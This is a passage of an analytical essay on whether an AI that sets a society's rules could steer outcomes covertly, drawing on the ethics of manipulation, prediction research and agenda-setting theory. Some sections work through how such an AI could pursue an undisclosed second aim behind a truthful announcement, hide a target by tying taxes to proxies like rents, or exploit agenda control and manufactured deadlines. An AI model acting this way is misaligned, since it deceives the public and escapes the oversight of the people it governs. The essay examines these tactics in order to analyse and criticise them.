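An AI can foresee a result without steering people towards it. Philosophers often explain the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it with two bomber pilots. One attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will also kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of people to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Many people think the second pilot acts worse, because he needs the deaths for his plan to work, while the first would be glad if everyone escaped. The principle behind this judgment is called the doctrine of double effect, and philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas.

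A similar test works for rules. Suppose the AI chooses a property tax because it is easy to collect, and foresees that the tax will empty some villages. If the AI would still have chosen this tax had it expected the villages to grow, then it foresaw their decline but didn't steer towards it.

But many people expect a superintelligence to choose by adding up points for the effects it predicts. Such an AI might give the tax 30 points for easy collection and take away 10 for the loss of the villages, then compare the total with the totals for other taxes. Any effect that carries points can change the decision, so the only effects the AI merely foresees are those it gives no points. An AI that didn't care whether villages died would hardly be more attractive than one that cared. The distinction between foreseen and intended effects therefore does very little to show that an AI that chooses this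 way isn't steering.

The distinction matters more for an AI that uses its forecasts sparingly. Suppose it discards the tenth of packages with the worst forecasts and picks at random from the rest. With a correlation of 0.5, this moves the expected result by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with 2.4 for picking the best of a million. In the example, the expected share of people living in cities would rise by 0.4 percentage points. An AI could therefore avoid most of the disasters it foresees while steering very little, but it would also give up most of the good it could do by choosing the best package.

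The fact that any set of rules will affect the size of cities doesn't settle whether the AI may choose its rules to change that size. A defender of the AI might answer that someone has to choose a package, and that any package will push society somewhere. People make the same argument about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed underground train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

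The argument about rules doesn't need to settle whether a machine can have intentions, or whether manipulation requires them, because steering is defined only by whether the system selected the package on account of its predicted outcome. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones make users buy more. It may end up using tricks that we would call manipulative in a human, even though its designers never planned or foresaw them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't require intentions, and others that the algorithm only does something similar to manipulation. Another possibility is to blame the designer for taking too little care. Under the definition used here, the website algorithm would be steering only if it predicted sales rather than merely reacting to past ones, but an AI that ranks packages by their forecasts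 is clearly steering.

### If the AI announces its aim

The AI could try to answer the charge of covertness by stating, when it publishes the rules, that it chose them because it expects them to put about 60% of people in large cities. People would then know the aim as well as the rules. If the statement is true and easy to understand, the influence is no longer hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense.

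How much it helps for the AI to announce its aim depends partly on when it does so. If people hear before anyone adopts the package, they can reject the package or ask for another. If they hear afterwards, a family that dislikes cities understands its situation better but can't do much to change it alone. On Klenk's account, the AI may still be manipulating people, because it can announce an aim without showing them why they should share it. Luc Bovens, a philosopher who has written on nudges, distinguishes several levels of transparency, which matter most for defaults.

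As with the housing office's reasons, people would also have to trust the AI's explanation of its rules. Yudkowsky warned in his 2022 list that an AI which understands its situation can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them. It could choose its explanation of the rules in the same way.

A truthful announcement can still omit one of the AI's aims. Suppose the AI wants larger cities, as it says, but also wants people to have fewer children, and the two outcomes are uncorrelated across the packages. It could take the thousand packages with the best forecasts for cities and pick the one with the best forecast for small families. If forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 for both aims, it would still get about 1.7 standard deviations of its announced aim, or some 57% of people in cities, and about 1.6 standard deviations of its undisclosed aim. An announcement would need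 to cover every outcome that influenced the choice, and people would need a way to check that it did.

### If the outcome is good

Another defence is that the AI does steer people, but they will be glad it did. If one package leads to peace and another to war, few people would want the AI to draw lots between them for the sake of their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a police interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most philosophers would not say that he acts wrongly on balance.

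Many of them would still say that manipulation counts against what he does. In the entry's other main example, a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. This may well be the right thing to do, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Renzo explains that good intentions don't remove the problem, because someone who manipulates you for your own good makes your happiness their aim but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

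Other philosophers object less to manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people able to make their own choices, and that people with full autonomy would not always reject it, since courtship depends on a fair amount of it. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so anyone who objects to it has to say which right it infringes. When an AI chooses a country's rules, the obvious candidate is people's right to a say in what kind of country they live in. People have that right even if the AI's choice turns out well, although a bad outcome would make matters worse.

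The benefits can also justify only the steering needed to get them. To avoid a war, the AI might need to rule out some packages, but it wouldn't need to decide how many people live in cities. Suppose it found three packages that all led to peace but had very different effects on cities, families and wealth. It could publish its forecasts for each and let people vote. They would still be choosing from a short list the AI had drawn up, using forecasts they couldn't fully check, but its preference for cities would no longer decide among the three. If the AI could easily hold the vote but chose for them anyway, the peace wouldn't justify imposing its preference for cities.

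## The case that no designer could steer a society through fixed rules

Sceptics give four reasons to doubt that an AI could predict a society well enough to steer it through rules: the necessary facts are scattered among millions of people, small errors grow, people behave differently once the rules change, and a rule-setter that has promised not to change its rules can't correct its mistakes.

### Scattered knowledge

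Hayek's argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) applies to anyone who needs to know what millions of people will do. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. This knowledge soon goes out of date. It also can't reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be important.

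Faster computers don't solve the problem. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) said that computers could easily work out predictions if someone supplied all the facts, but that often nobody could collect them. For example, to predict the result of a ball game between evenly matched players, we would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment.

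Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI lets central decision-makers learn more of these facts. Walmart's head office can now learn from sales data what only a local shopkeeper used to know. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain already used a central computer system to tell shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people may keep an advantage in rare situations and in judging unusual tastes, but expect this advantage to shrink.

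Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI can collect information but not knowledge. Some knowledge arises only when people act in a particular situation, and some of it they never put into words. A baker may not know what she would accept for the last loaf on a rainy day until a customer makes an offer, so there is nothing to collect beforehand. Thinking Machines, itself an AI company, cites Hayek in a statement quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026) and argues that gathering knowledge for a central intelligence runs into the same difficulty as central planning.

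Steering requires much less knowledge than planning, though. A planner has to decide who gets tin, but someone who only wants people to use less of it can tax it. Hayek's best-known example shows why this would work. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less, although hardly any of them know why and nobody could list them all.

Hayek also accepts that we can predict the general character of an outcome but not its details, which he calls pattern prediction. A football league that doubled the width of its goals could expect higher scores but couldn't predict who would win each match. He wanted policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape each result. But gardeners still choose what to plant, even though they can't decide where each leaf will grow.

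### Predicting individual lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested how well anyone could predict what happens to particular families in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams data from a study of more than 4,000 American families with children born around 1999. The data included thousands of facts about each family, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams used these to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered hardship, eviction or a layoff, or included someone in job training. The organisers held back some of the answers to score the predictions.

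The scores are *R*² values, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing the average every time. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports best scores of around 0.2 for several outcomes. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one that used four variables chosen by an expert. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They concluded that we should expect many predictions about people's lives to fail, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

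Similar methods have done no better since. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Household income was a rare success, with an *R*² of 0.53. These results are preliminary, come from half the families, and do not cover the newest methods. There is some evidence that newer methods can do well elsewhere. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models predicted both outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better.

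An *R*² of 0.2 would be more useful to a rule-setter than it sounds. *R*² is roughly the square of the correlation between forecasts and results, so 0.2 corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.45. That is close to the 0.5 that let the rule-setter in the earlier example put nearly 60% of people in cities instead of 50%. An *R*² of 0.03 corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.17. But the Challenge measured how well models could tell families apart, and that skill may not carry over to comparing rule packages, which is what a rule-setter has to do.

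An average can also be easy to predict when individual outcomes are impossible to predict. Suppose each of a million families has a 30% chance of moving to a city, and nobody can tell which ones will go. A forecaster would score 0 on individual families. Yet if the families decide independently, the share that moves will almost certainly be between 29.8% and 30.2%.

Real families read the same news and copy each other. If the correlation between any two families' decisions is only 0.01, the share that moves could easily be five percentage points higher or lower than expected, however many families there are. Hayek also denied that large numbers explain why economic totals are so stable. He credited people's constant adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. These adjustments may help a forecaster because they absorb shocks the forecaster doesn't know about,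 but they may also absorb some of the effect the rule-setter intends.

### Small errors that grow

Even someone with almost perfect information could not predict a *chaotic* system far ahead, because tiny differences in its starting point grow until they dominate the result. The logistic map, a one-line model of a population, shows how quickly this can happen. Let *x* be the number of fish in a lake, as a share of the most it could ever hold, and let next year's share always be 4*x*(1 − *x*). The fish multiply when they are few and die off when they are crowded. Suppose the true share is 0.3000, but a warden measures it as 0.3001.

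| Year | True share | Warden's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0860 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

The forecast is tolerable for eight years. In the fourteenth year, the warden expects a full lake and finds it nearly empty. The error doubles each year on average, so a count ten times as accurate would extend useful forecasts by only three or four years.

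The long-run average is much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, the lake will be 50% full on average. If the warden lets anglers take 4.25% of the fish each year, the 4 in the formula becomes 3.83, and the lake settles into a three-year cycle in which it is about 16%, 50% and 96% full. The average rises to 54%. A warden who knew the formula could therefore increase the average number of fish by letting people catch them, and few anglers would guess this from reading the rule.

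But the warden does need the right formula. If the true multiplier were 3.9 instead of 4, the same fishing rule would not produce the three-year cycle. Nobody knows a formula for a whole society, let alone one that accurate. A rule-setter that predicts averages doesn't need to know a society's exact starting state, but it still needs a good model of how the society works.

### How people respond to new rules

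In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits the past can fail as soon as someone uses it to make policy. A pattern in people's behaviour may depend on what they expect under the current policy, so it can disappear when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose only 1% of a city's bus passengers travel without a ticket. If a manager decides that ticket inspectors are a waste of money and dismisses them, more passengers will travel without a ticket, because the inspectors were keeping the figure low. Machine learning has the same weakness because, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it works best where "the past looks like the future".

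*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about advanced AI. Once an AI acts in a society, people, organisations and other AI systems adapt to it. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern from the past, the faster they make that pattern obsolete. The paper's extreme case is an imagined AI that can predict everything except how the world will respond to it.

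The usual answer to Lucas is to model what people want and how they form expectations, because these should change less than their behaviour. A bus manager who understood why passengers bought tickets would have kept the inspectors. Trivedi and colleagues themselves say that adaptations may be "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind".

People also need a reason to adapt in a way that defeats the rule-setter's aim. A family that saves money by living in a city has little reason to leave. People who lose out are more likely to resist. Village councils, for example, might cut their own taxes to keep residents, and the AI would have to predict that response too. Adaptation is therefore a bigger obstacle to rules that work against people's interests than to rules that give each person a good reason to do what the rule-setter wants.

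### Fixed and amendable rules

An AI that keeps its rules stable, as Yudkowsky proposes, can't adjust them in response to their results, so it can make an outcome more likely but can't reliably hit a target. Suppose that unpredictable events move the share of people living in cities up or down by about one percentage point each year, and that these changes last. After 50 years, they will typically have added up to a shift of about seven points. An AI that picked its rules to raise the share to 60% could easily end up with 53% or 67%. The share would still be about ten points higher, on average, than if the AI had picked its rules at random, because the same events would have happened under those rules too.

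If the AI could amend the rules, it could reach its target with far less foresight. If it adjusted one tax each year after seeing the latest figures, and people responded quickly, it could undo most of each year's drift, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Repeated measurements would also let it catch small errors before they grew and see how people had adapted instead of having to predict it. Each amendment could be as simple and public as the original rule.

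In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that nobody can design an institution once and assume it will work, because people respond to rules in unexpected ways and rules that work separately may not work together. These are good reasons to want rules that someone can amend. Törnberg is writing about institutions for AI agents, and wants humans to keep authority over the aims those institutions serve.

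An AI's ability to steer a society through rules depends partly on who can amend them. If only people can, they can move away from results they dislike, provided they notice them in time. If only the AI can, people lose the stability they were promised, and the AI gains much more control over the outcome. If both can, the AI may have an advantage in speed. Trivedi and colleagues point out that it can make in days the kind of change that takes an organisation months. Even an AI that could only propose amendments for a public vote could adjust its proposals as the votes came in.

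A fixed rule can also respond to changing conditions. Some countries tie the pension age to life expectancy, so that it rises as people live longer. An AI could similarly write a permanent rule that cuts property tax in cities whenever less than 60% of the population lives in them. This would correct some of the drift without an amendment, but anyone who read the rule would see the target. To hide its aim, the AI would have to tie the tax to something less revealing that moves with the size of cities, such as rents, and would then have less precise control over the share of people living in cities.

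### The unforeseen effects of ordinary laws

Sceptics can also point out that human laws have always had unexpected effects. In 1696, England began taxing houses by their number of windows. Anyone could understand the rule, and Parliament wanted only the money. But owners bricked up windows and builders put in fewer, so for a century and a half many people lived in darker, stuffier homes. If people tolerated such effects from Parliament, it may seem odd to object to them when an AI sets the rules.

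Parliament, however, did not choose the tax to make rooms dark. Effects that nobody selected are not steering, however large or harmful, and an AI's rules would have some of those too. Selected effects add up to larger changes. Suppose twenty laws each move the share of people living in cities by half a percentage point. If nobody chose the laws to change that share, some will raise it and others will lower it, and together they will typically move it by about two points. If someone chose all twenty to raise it, they will raise it by ten.

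Human lawmakers also steer society when they can. The lawmakers who wrote Germany's cattle tariff knew it would favour the Swiss, but they were aiming at an immediate effect on one trade. Lawmakers can rarely foresee what twenty laws will do together over fifty years, so most of the long-run effects of human law are unintended. An AI with better forecasts could choose more of those effects.

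## How much power lies in setting the agenda

Economists and political scientists have found that an *agenda setter*, who decides which proposals people vote on and in what order, can have a great deal of power, even when everyone votes freely and knows exactly what each proposal would do. Requiring a majority to approve every rule package would keep an AI from simply imposing one that most people dislike, but it might not stop the AI from steering people if the AI also set the agenda.

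### One vote on one issue

Suppose the people of a town disagree only about how much to spend on schools, and each is less happy the further the budget is from the amount they want. If they lined up from the one who wants to spend least to the one who wants to spend most, the person in the middle would be the median voter. Say she wants to spend $100 million. Her figure beats any other in a two-way vote, because everyone who wants more will join her against a lower figure, and everyone who wants less will join her against a higher one. Two candidates competing for office would therefore both have to promise $100 million. Economists call this the median voter result.

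Romer and Rosenthal pointed out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) that the result depends on competition between proposals. In many places, a single official or committee proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Their typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who wants the largest budget he can get, perhaps because he sincerely believes in education. The law, not the superintendent, sets the fallback, which is what the schools get if the proposal fails.

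If the median voter wants $100 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending, a fallback of $40 million is no better for her than a budget of $160 million, so the superintendent can pass any budget up to $160 million. If the fallback is $80 million, he can pass at most $120 million. In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the fallback is a lower amount *r*, the limit is 2*m* − *r*. If the fallback is $100 million or more, he can't get a majority for any increase.

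A reform that seems to give voters more control can therefore leave them worse off, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If the law lets the superintendent spend $80 million without asking anyone, the town ends up with a budget of $120 million. If the law requires approval for every dollar, the fallback is zero, and he can get $200 million by threatening to close the schools.

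They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district had to hold a vote only if it wanted to spend more than a legal limit. The limit started from a base related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. By 1978 it had grown about 37-fold, but districts that had spent little in 1916 still had low limits. Their fallbacks therefore differed mostly for reasons unrelated to what voters now wanted, which would help a researcher separate the effect of the fallback from the effect of public opinion.

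### When majorities go round in circles

On a single issue, the median voter will at least refuse anything she likes less than the fallback. With two issues, there is usually no median voter to do this. Suppose the town has three voters and now votes on parks as well as schools. Ann wants to spend $40 million on each. Bill wants $60 million for schools and $40 million for parks, and Cath wants the reverse. Each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own favourite on a graph of school spending against park spending. The town currently spends $45 million on each.

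| Current budget (schools, parks) | Proposal | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 | 54, 54 | Bill and Cath |
| 54, 54 | 54, 27 | Ann and Bill |
| 54, 27 | 27, 27 | Ann and Cath |
| 27, 27 | 72, 72 | Bill and Cath |

After four votes, the town spends $72 million on each, and all three voters would rather have kept the original budget. Three more votes of the same kind would take it to $90 million on each. To find each proposal, the agenda setter draws a line through two voters' favourite budgets. Both voters like any budget exactly as much as its mirror image on the other side of the line, so the agenda setter can propose something just short of the current budget's mirror image, and both will vote for it.

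This is a *majority cycle*, in which each budget loses to the next and the last one loses to the first. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if voters decide by majority rule on two or more issues, and each prefers policies closer to their own favourite, then either some policy can survive a vote against every other, or a chain of winning proposals leads from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to other smooth preferences in 1978, and it is now known as the McKelvey–Schofield theorem. Policies that can survive every vote are rare when there are several issues, but if Ann's, Bill's and Cath's favourite budgets lay on a straight line, the middle one would beat all the others.

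The setter's route works only if people treat each vote as if it were the last. Ann supports cutting both budgets to $27 million because that is closer to what she wants. If she knew that the next proposal would be $72 million and would pass, she would vote no.

### Four policies and three voters

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines how much this kind of foresight protects voters. In its main example, a group must choose one of four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The agenda setter, who has no vote, ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst. Of the three voters, here called Dana, Eli and Fay, Dana ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, Eli ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and Fay ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The table gives the result of a straight vote between each pair.

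| Pair | Dana | Eli | Fay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* or *x* | *w* | *x* | *w* | *w*, 2–1 |
| *w* or *y* | *w* | *y* | *y* | *y*, 2–1 |
| *w* or *z* | *z* | *z* | *z* | *z*, 3–0 |
| *x* or *y* | *x* | *x* | *y* | *x*, 2–1 |
| *x* or *z* | *z* | *x* | *z* | *z*, 2–1 |
| *y* or *z* | *z* | *y* | *y* | *y*, 2–1 |

The group starts with *z*, the setter's least favourite policy. She proposes *y*, which beats *z*, then *x*, which beats *y*, and finally *w*, which beats *x*. She now has her favourite, even though all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

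### Voters who look ahead

In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast studied a setter who has to fix her list of proposals in advance, with voters who can work out where each vote will lead. As Ali and colleagues explain, Shepsle and Weingast found that the voters' foresight limits the setter considerably. She can reach only policies that the starting policy doesn't *cover*. One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. In the example, the setter can't get *w* because *z* covers it: *z* beats *w*, and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*.

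She can still get *x* by announcing that she will propose *x* first and *y* second. A majority prefers *z* to *x*, but the voters know that if they reject *x*, *y* will then beat *z*. Their choice is therefore between *x* and *y*, and they approve *x* because a majority prefers it to *y*.

Shepsle and Weingast considered only amendment agendas, in which each proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that legislatures often use other kinds of agenda, and that allowing these gives the agenda setter more influence even over voters who look ahead.

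Ali and colleagues keep the amendment procedure but drop the fixed list. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, as a committee chair usually can. This gives her more flexibility, but she can't commit to a proposal she won't want to make later. To find out which effect matters more, they work backwards from the last vote.

In the last vote, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that would win. If *z* is in force, only *y* would win, so the group ends up with *y*. If *y* is in force, the group ends up with *x*, and if *x* is in force, the group ends up with *w*.

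Now suppose two votes remain and *z* is in force. The setter proposes *y*. If the voters refuse, *z* will still be in force at the last vote, and they will end up with *y*. If they agree, *y* will be in force at the last vote, and they will end up with *x*. A majority prefers *x* to *y*, so the proposal passes. The table gives the final policy for every starting point.

| Policy in force | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
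|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

With three votes left and *z* in force, the setter again proposes *y*. Refusing leads to *x*, as the middle column of results shows, and agreeing leads to *w*. Dana and Fay both prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote yes. Dana votes for her least favourite policy because she can see that it leads to her second choice. The setter makes the same proposals, in the same order, that worked on short-sighted voters, but now Dana and Fay vote for all three proposals, while Eli, who likes *w* least, votes against each one.

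The setter could even propose *w* at the outset. Dana and Fay prefer the current policy, *z*, but they would vote for *w* because they know that keeping *z* for now would eventually lead to *x*.

Eli and Fay would both do better if they could agree to accept *y* and nothing else, since each prefers *y* to *w*. But if *y* were still in force at the last vote, the setter would propose *x*, Eli's favourite, and Eli would have good reason to break the agreement. Fay foresees this and prefers *w* to *x*, so she breaks the agreement first by accepting *w*. The voters have no way to bind themselves to the agreement, and understanding the situation better can't make up for that.

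The setter gets her way here because the preferences are *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if preferences are manipulable, assuming that nobody is indifferent between any two policies and that the number of rounds of voting is at least the number of policies minus one.

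When it fails, the setter can get stuck. Suppose opinion shifted so that *x* beat both *z* and *w*, and *w* beat *y*, with the other results unchanged. Starting from *z*, the voters would know that they could get *x* at the last vote, so a majority would reject any proposal that led to a different outcome. The setter could get *w* if she could commit to proposing *w* first and *y* second. But nobody would believe her, because if *w* failed she would prefer to propose *x*. An AI that could make commitments that people could verify might not have this problem.

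### Why it helps to add issues

With three or more issues, manipulability almost always holds in the standard model, where people judge policies by distance from their own favourite. It often fails when there are only a few policies to choose from. It also fails when the only issue is how much to spend on schools, because if the budget is between the median voter's favourite and the setter's, a majority will reject any change the setter would prefer.

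To see why, suppose the policy is the position of a lamp in a large hall. Everyone has a favourite place for it, and the lamp is ten metres from the setter's. If she moves it one centimetre at right angles to the direction she wants, it ends up only about 0.005 millimetres further from her favourite place, but noticeably closer for anyone whose favourite place lies in the direction of the move. She can choose any such direction in a full circle, including up and down, and unless people's favourite places line up in an unusual way, one of them will please a majority. She can then add a step towards her own favourite place, small enough to keep the majority's support but large enough to leave her better off.

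A setter facing voters who look ahead generally needs three issues, although McKelvey's cycles need only two. With two issues, the lamp could move only across the floor, so the setter would have two sideways directions, left and right. In some places, one voter would want neither and the rest would divide equally, so she would have no majority for moving either way. With two issues, manipulability always fails if the setter's favourite policy lies outside the area between the voters' favourites.

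With three issues and enough rounds of voting, the setter can get as close as she likes to her favourite policy, even if the voters largely agree and she wants something none of them wants. If she must instead fix her list in advance, a later result of McKelvey's, cited by Ali and colleagues, implies that the final policy stays near the starting one, and gets closer to it the more the voters agree. Ali and colleagues' own result gives a setter a reason to combine issues. If the town is debating only schools and parks, she may gain by reopening a question about buses that everyone thought was settled, even if the current bus policy is exactly what she wants.

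A setter can do something similar with money. Suppose three residents each receive $100 from a fund of $300 that the setter manages. She proposes to give the first resident nothing and the other two $101 each, and keep the remaining $98. Next she proposes $1 for the first resident, nothing for the second and $102 for the third. Finally she proposes $2 for the first, $1 for the second and nothing for the third. Each proposal gives two of the three residents a dollar more than they had, so a majority votes yes, and after three votes the setter has $297.

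Ali and colleagues show that residents who looked ahead would do no better, provided they settle ties in a consistent way. Three rounds of voting are enough for the setter under any rule that requires a majority of up to two-thirds. A stricter rule only slows her down. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, she needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, so requiring 90 votes out of 100 would protect people for ten rounds at most. Giving every person a veto would stop her, but it would also let any one person block a change that helped everyone else.

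The setter can also manipulate any other question once money is added to it. She may not have to pay anyone in the end, because being able to offer payments is enough. In a version where the group chooses among public projects, she gets every project approved, including the wasteful ones, and the voters bear all the costs.

### A flying club and some experiments

Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to have and of what kinds. They designed the meeting's agenda to lead to the fleet they preferred, and the club chose that fleet. The other members did not know that theory was involved. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes the episode, along with laboratory experiments.

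Groups with many options often narrow them down before making a final choice. A club might vote on whether to buy any large planes, and only then on how many. The first question matters, as an example with Dana, Eli and Fay shows. Suppose they first vote between two pairs of policies, and each supports the pair that contains their favourite. Then they vote between the two policies in the winning pair.

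| First vote | Winning pair | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| *w* and *x*, or *y* and *z* | *y* and *z* | *y* |
| *w* and *y*, or *x* and *z* | *x* and *z* | *z* |
| *w* and *z*, or *x* and *y* | *x* and *y* | *x* |

There are only three ways to pair up four policies, and each gives a different winner. Nobody has changed their mind or misunderstood anything.

Levine and Plott paid laboratory volunteers according to which option their group chose. By offering people different amounts for the same option, they could give a group any preferences they wanted, then change only the agenda. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which presents the theory and experiments, concludes that in some circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. It adds that nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was.

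The agenda was still a predominant factor in what groups chose when Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed an experiment to encourage discussion, which might be expected to help people notice its influence.

These results show that agendas can decide outcomes for real people as well as in theory. But the researchers studied small groups making single decisions, and in the laboratory they assigned everyone's preferences. Evidence from legislatures suggests a weaker effect, far short of dictatorship. Ali and colleagues cite Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy. They also cite Alexander Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure, so donors evidently think this influence is worth paying for.

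### What weakens the setter

In all these models, the setter knows what the voters want. Suppose the superintendent believes that the median voter wants $100 million for schools, but she wants $90 million. With a fallback of $40 million, he proposes $160 million. She will accept no more than $140 million, so the proposal fails and the schools get $40 million. A sensible superintendent who was unsure what she wanted would ask for less. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends the model to setters who don't know who will turn out to vote or who can exploit a series of elections. An AI that could predict people's votes accurately would have less need for caution.

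The setter also needs to be the only one making proposals. If a rival could offer $100 million after the superintendent proposed $160 million, the median voter would no longer have to choose between too much and too little. With several issues, competition may not produce a stable result, because any proposal can lose to another, but it does stop one person from choosing the whole sequence of proposals. Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda, or when voters form blocs so that the setter can't play them off against each other.

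Less obviously, the setter needs a deadline. Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay keep voting until the setter stops proposing changes or loses a vote. Starting from *z*, they accept *y*. The setter would then like to propose *x*, which is Eli's favourite. Eli could safely vote for *x* just before a deadline, but without one he knows that *w*, which he likes least, would immediately replace it. So he and Fay reject *x*, and the group keeps *y*. The setter does worse than she would with three votes, because she can't promise to leave *x* alone.

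Building on two earlier studies of voting without a deadline, by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong and by Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, Ali and colleagues show that an agenda setter never does better with unlimited votes than with a single one, and often does worse. She does best with several votes and a fixed end, so she may gain by manufacturing a crisis that forces a decision. The voters need to learn of the deadline only a few rounds before it arrives.

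### From ordering votes to choosing rules

An AI that proposes one fixed package and then leaves can't lead people through a series of votes, so its position is closer to the superintendent's. Suppose its package would make every household $5,000 a year richer but would also crowd people into large cities, and most households would pay up to $4,000 a year to avoid that. A majority would vote for the package. They would prefer one with the money and without the crowding, but the AI hasn't offered it. The worse people's lives would be without any package, the more unwanted effects the AI could include and still win the vote.

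A vote may also rule out less than it seems to. In the four-policy example, a majority prefers *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *w*, so a setter could defend any of the four by truthfully saying that a majority preferred it to the alternative offered. Adding a test of majority approval would therefore exclude none of the four, although the voters care a good deal about which one they get. This supports the premise that many rule packages can pass every public test.

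But the agenda models assume that everyone can see how the policies differ and has an opinion about the differences. Their results therefore don't show whether harmless-looking rules, such as twenty minor details of a country's laws, could lead to a very different society over fifty years.

Voters in the models also know far more than the public would. Dana can trace each vote to its final result, but people who can't foresee what a rule package will do can't reason backwards. Like the two neighbours choosing between tax rules, they might accept whatever the AI proposed, and the AI wouldn't need a cycle to get its way. But people who know they can't foresee the effects may refuse a package out of caution, which voters in these models have no reason to do.

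The models show that closing the foresight gap might not be enough. Dana, Eli and Fay know as much as the setter, yet they end up with a policy they all like less than the one they had. If an AI controlled the agenda, a public with equally good forecasts could lose to it in the same way.

When people can amend the rules, the power of setting the agenda depends heavily on whether there is a last vote. A constitution that people can always revise resembles the case without a deadline, in which Eli and Fay could stop at *y*. This protects voters only if they can see where the next amendment would lead, and the protection disappears if the AI can persuade them that they must settle the matter by a certain date.

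The order of voting would matter even if the AI only drew up a shortlist, like the three peaceful packages considered earlier. Suppose one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If people vote on two packages first and then put the winner against the third, and they treat each vote separately, the package held back for the second vote always wins. If they look ahead to the second vote when casting the first, a different package wins, but the order still determines which one. An AI that let people vote freely on its three packages but set the order of the votes would therefore still determine the outcome.

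## Whether people are steered by defaults they know about

Dana, Eli and Fay can't escape the agenda setter even when they foresee every vote, because none of them can change the outcome alone. A default is much easier to escape. If an employer puts new staff into a pension plan unless they object, anyone who would rather have the money now can opt out by filling in a form. So if knowing about a rule ever protects people from its effect, it should protect them from defaults.

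### How a default works

A graph in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares workers hired before and after a pension plan introduced automatic enrolment at 3% of pay. Of those hired before, who had to sign up for themselves, about 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% by the twentieth. Workers hired afterwards took part at much higher rates, and nearly all were in the plan by about the 34th month.

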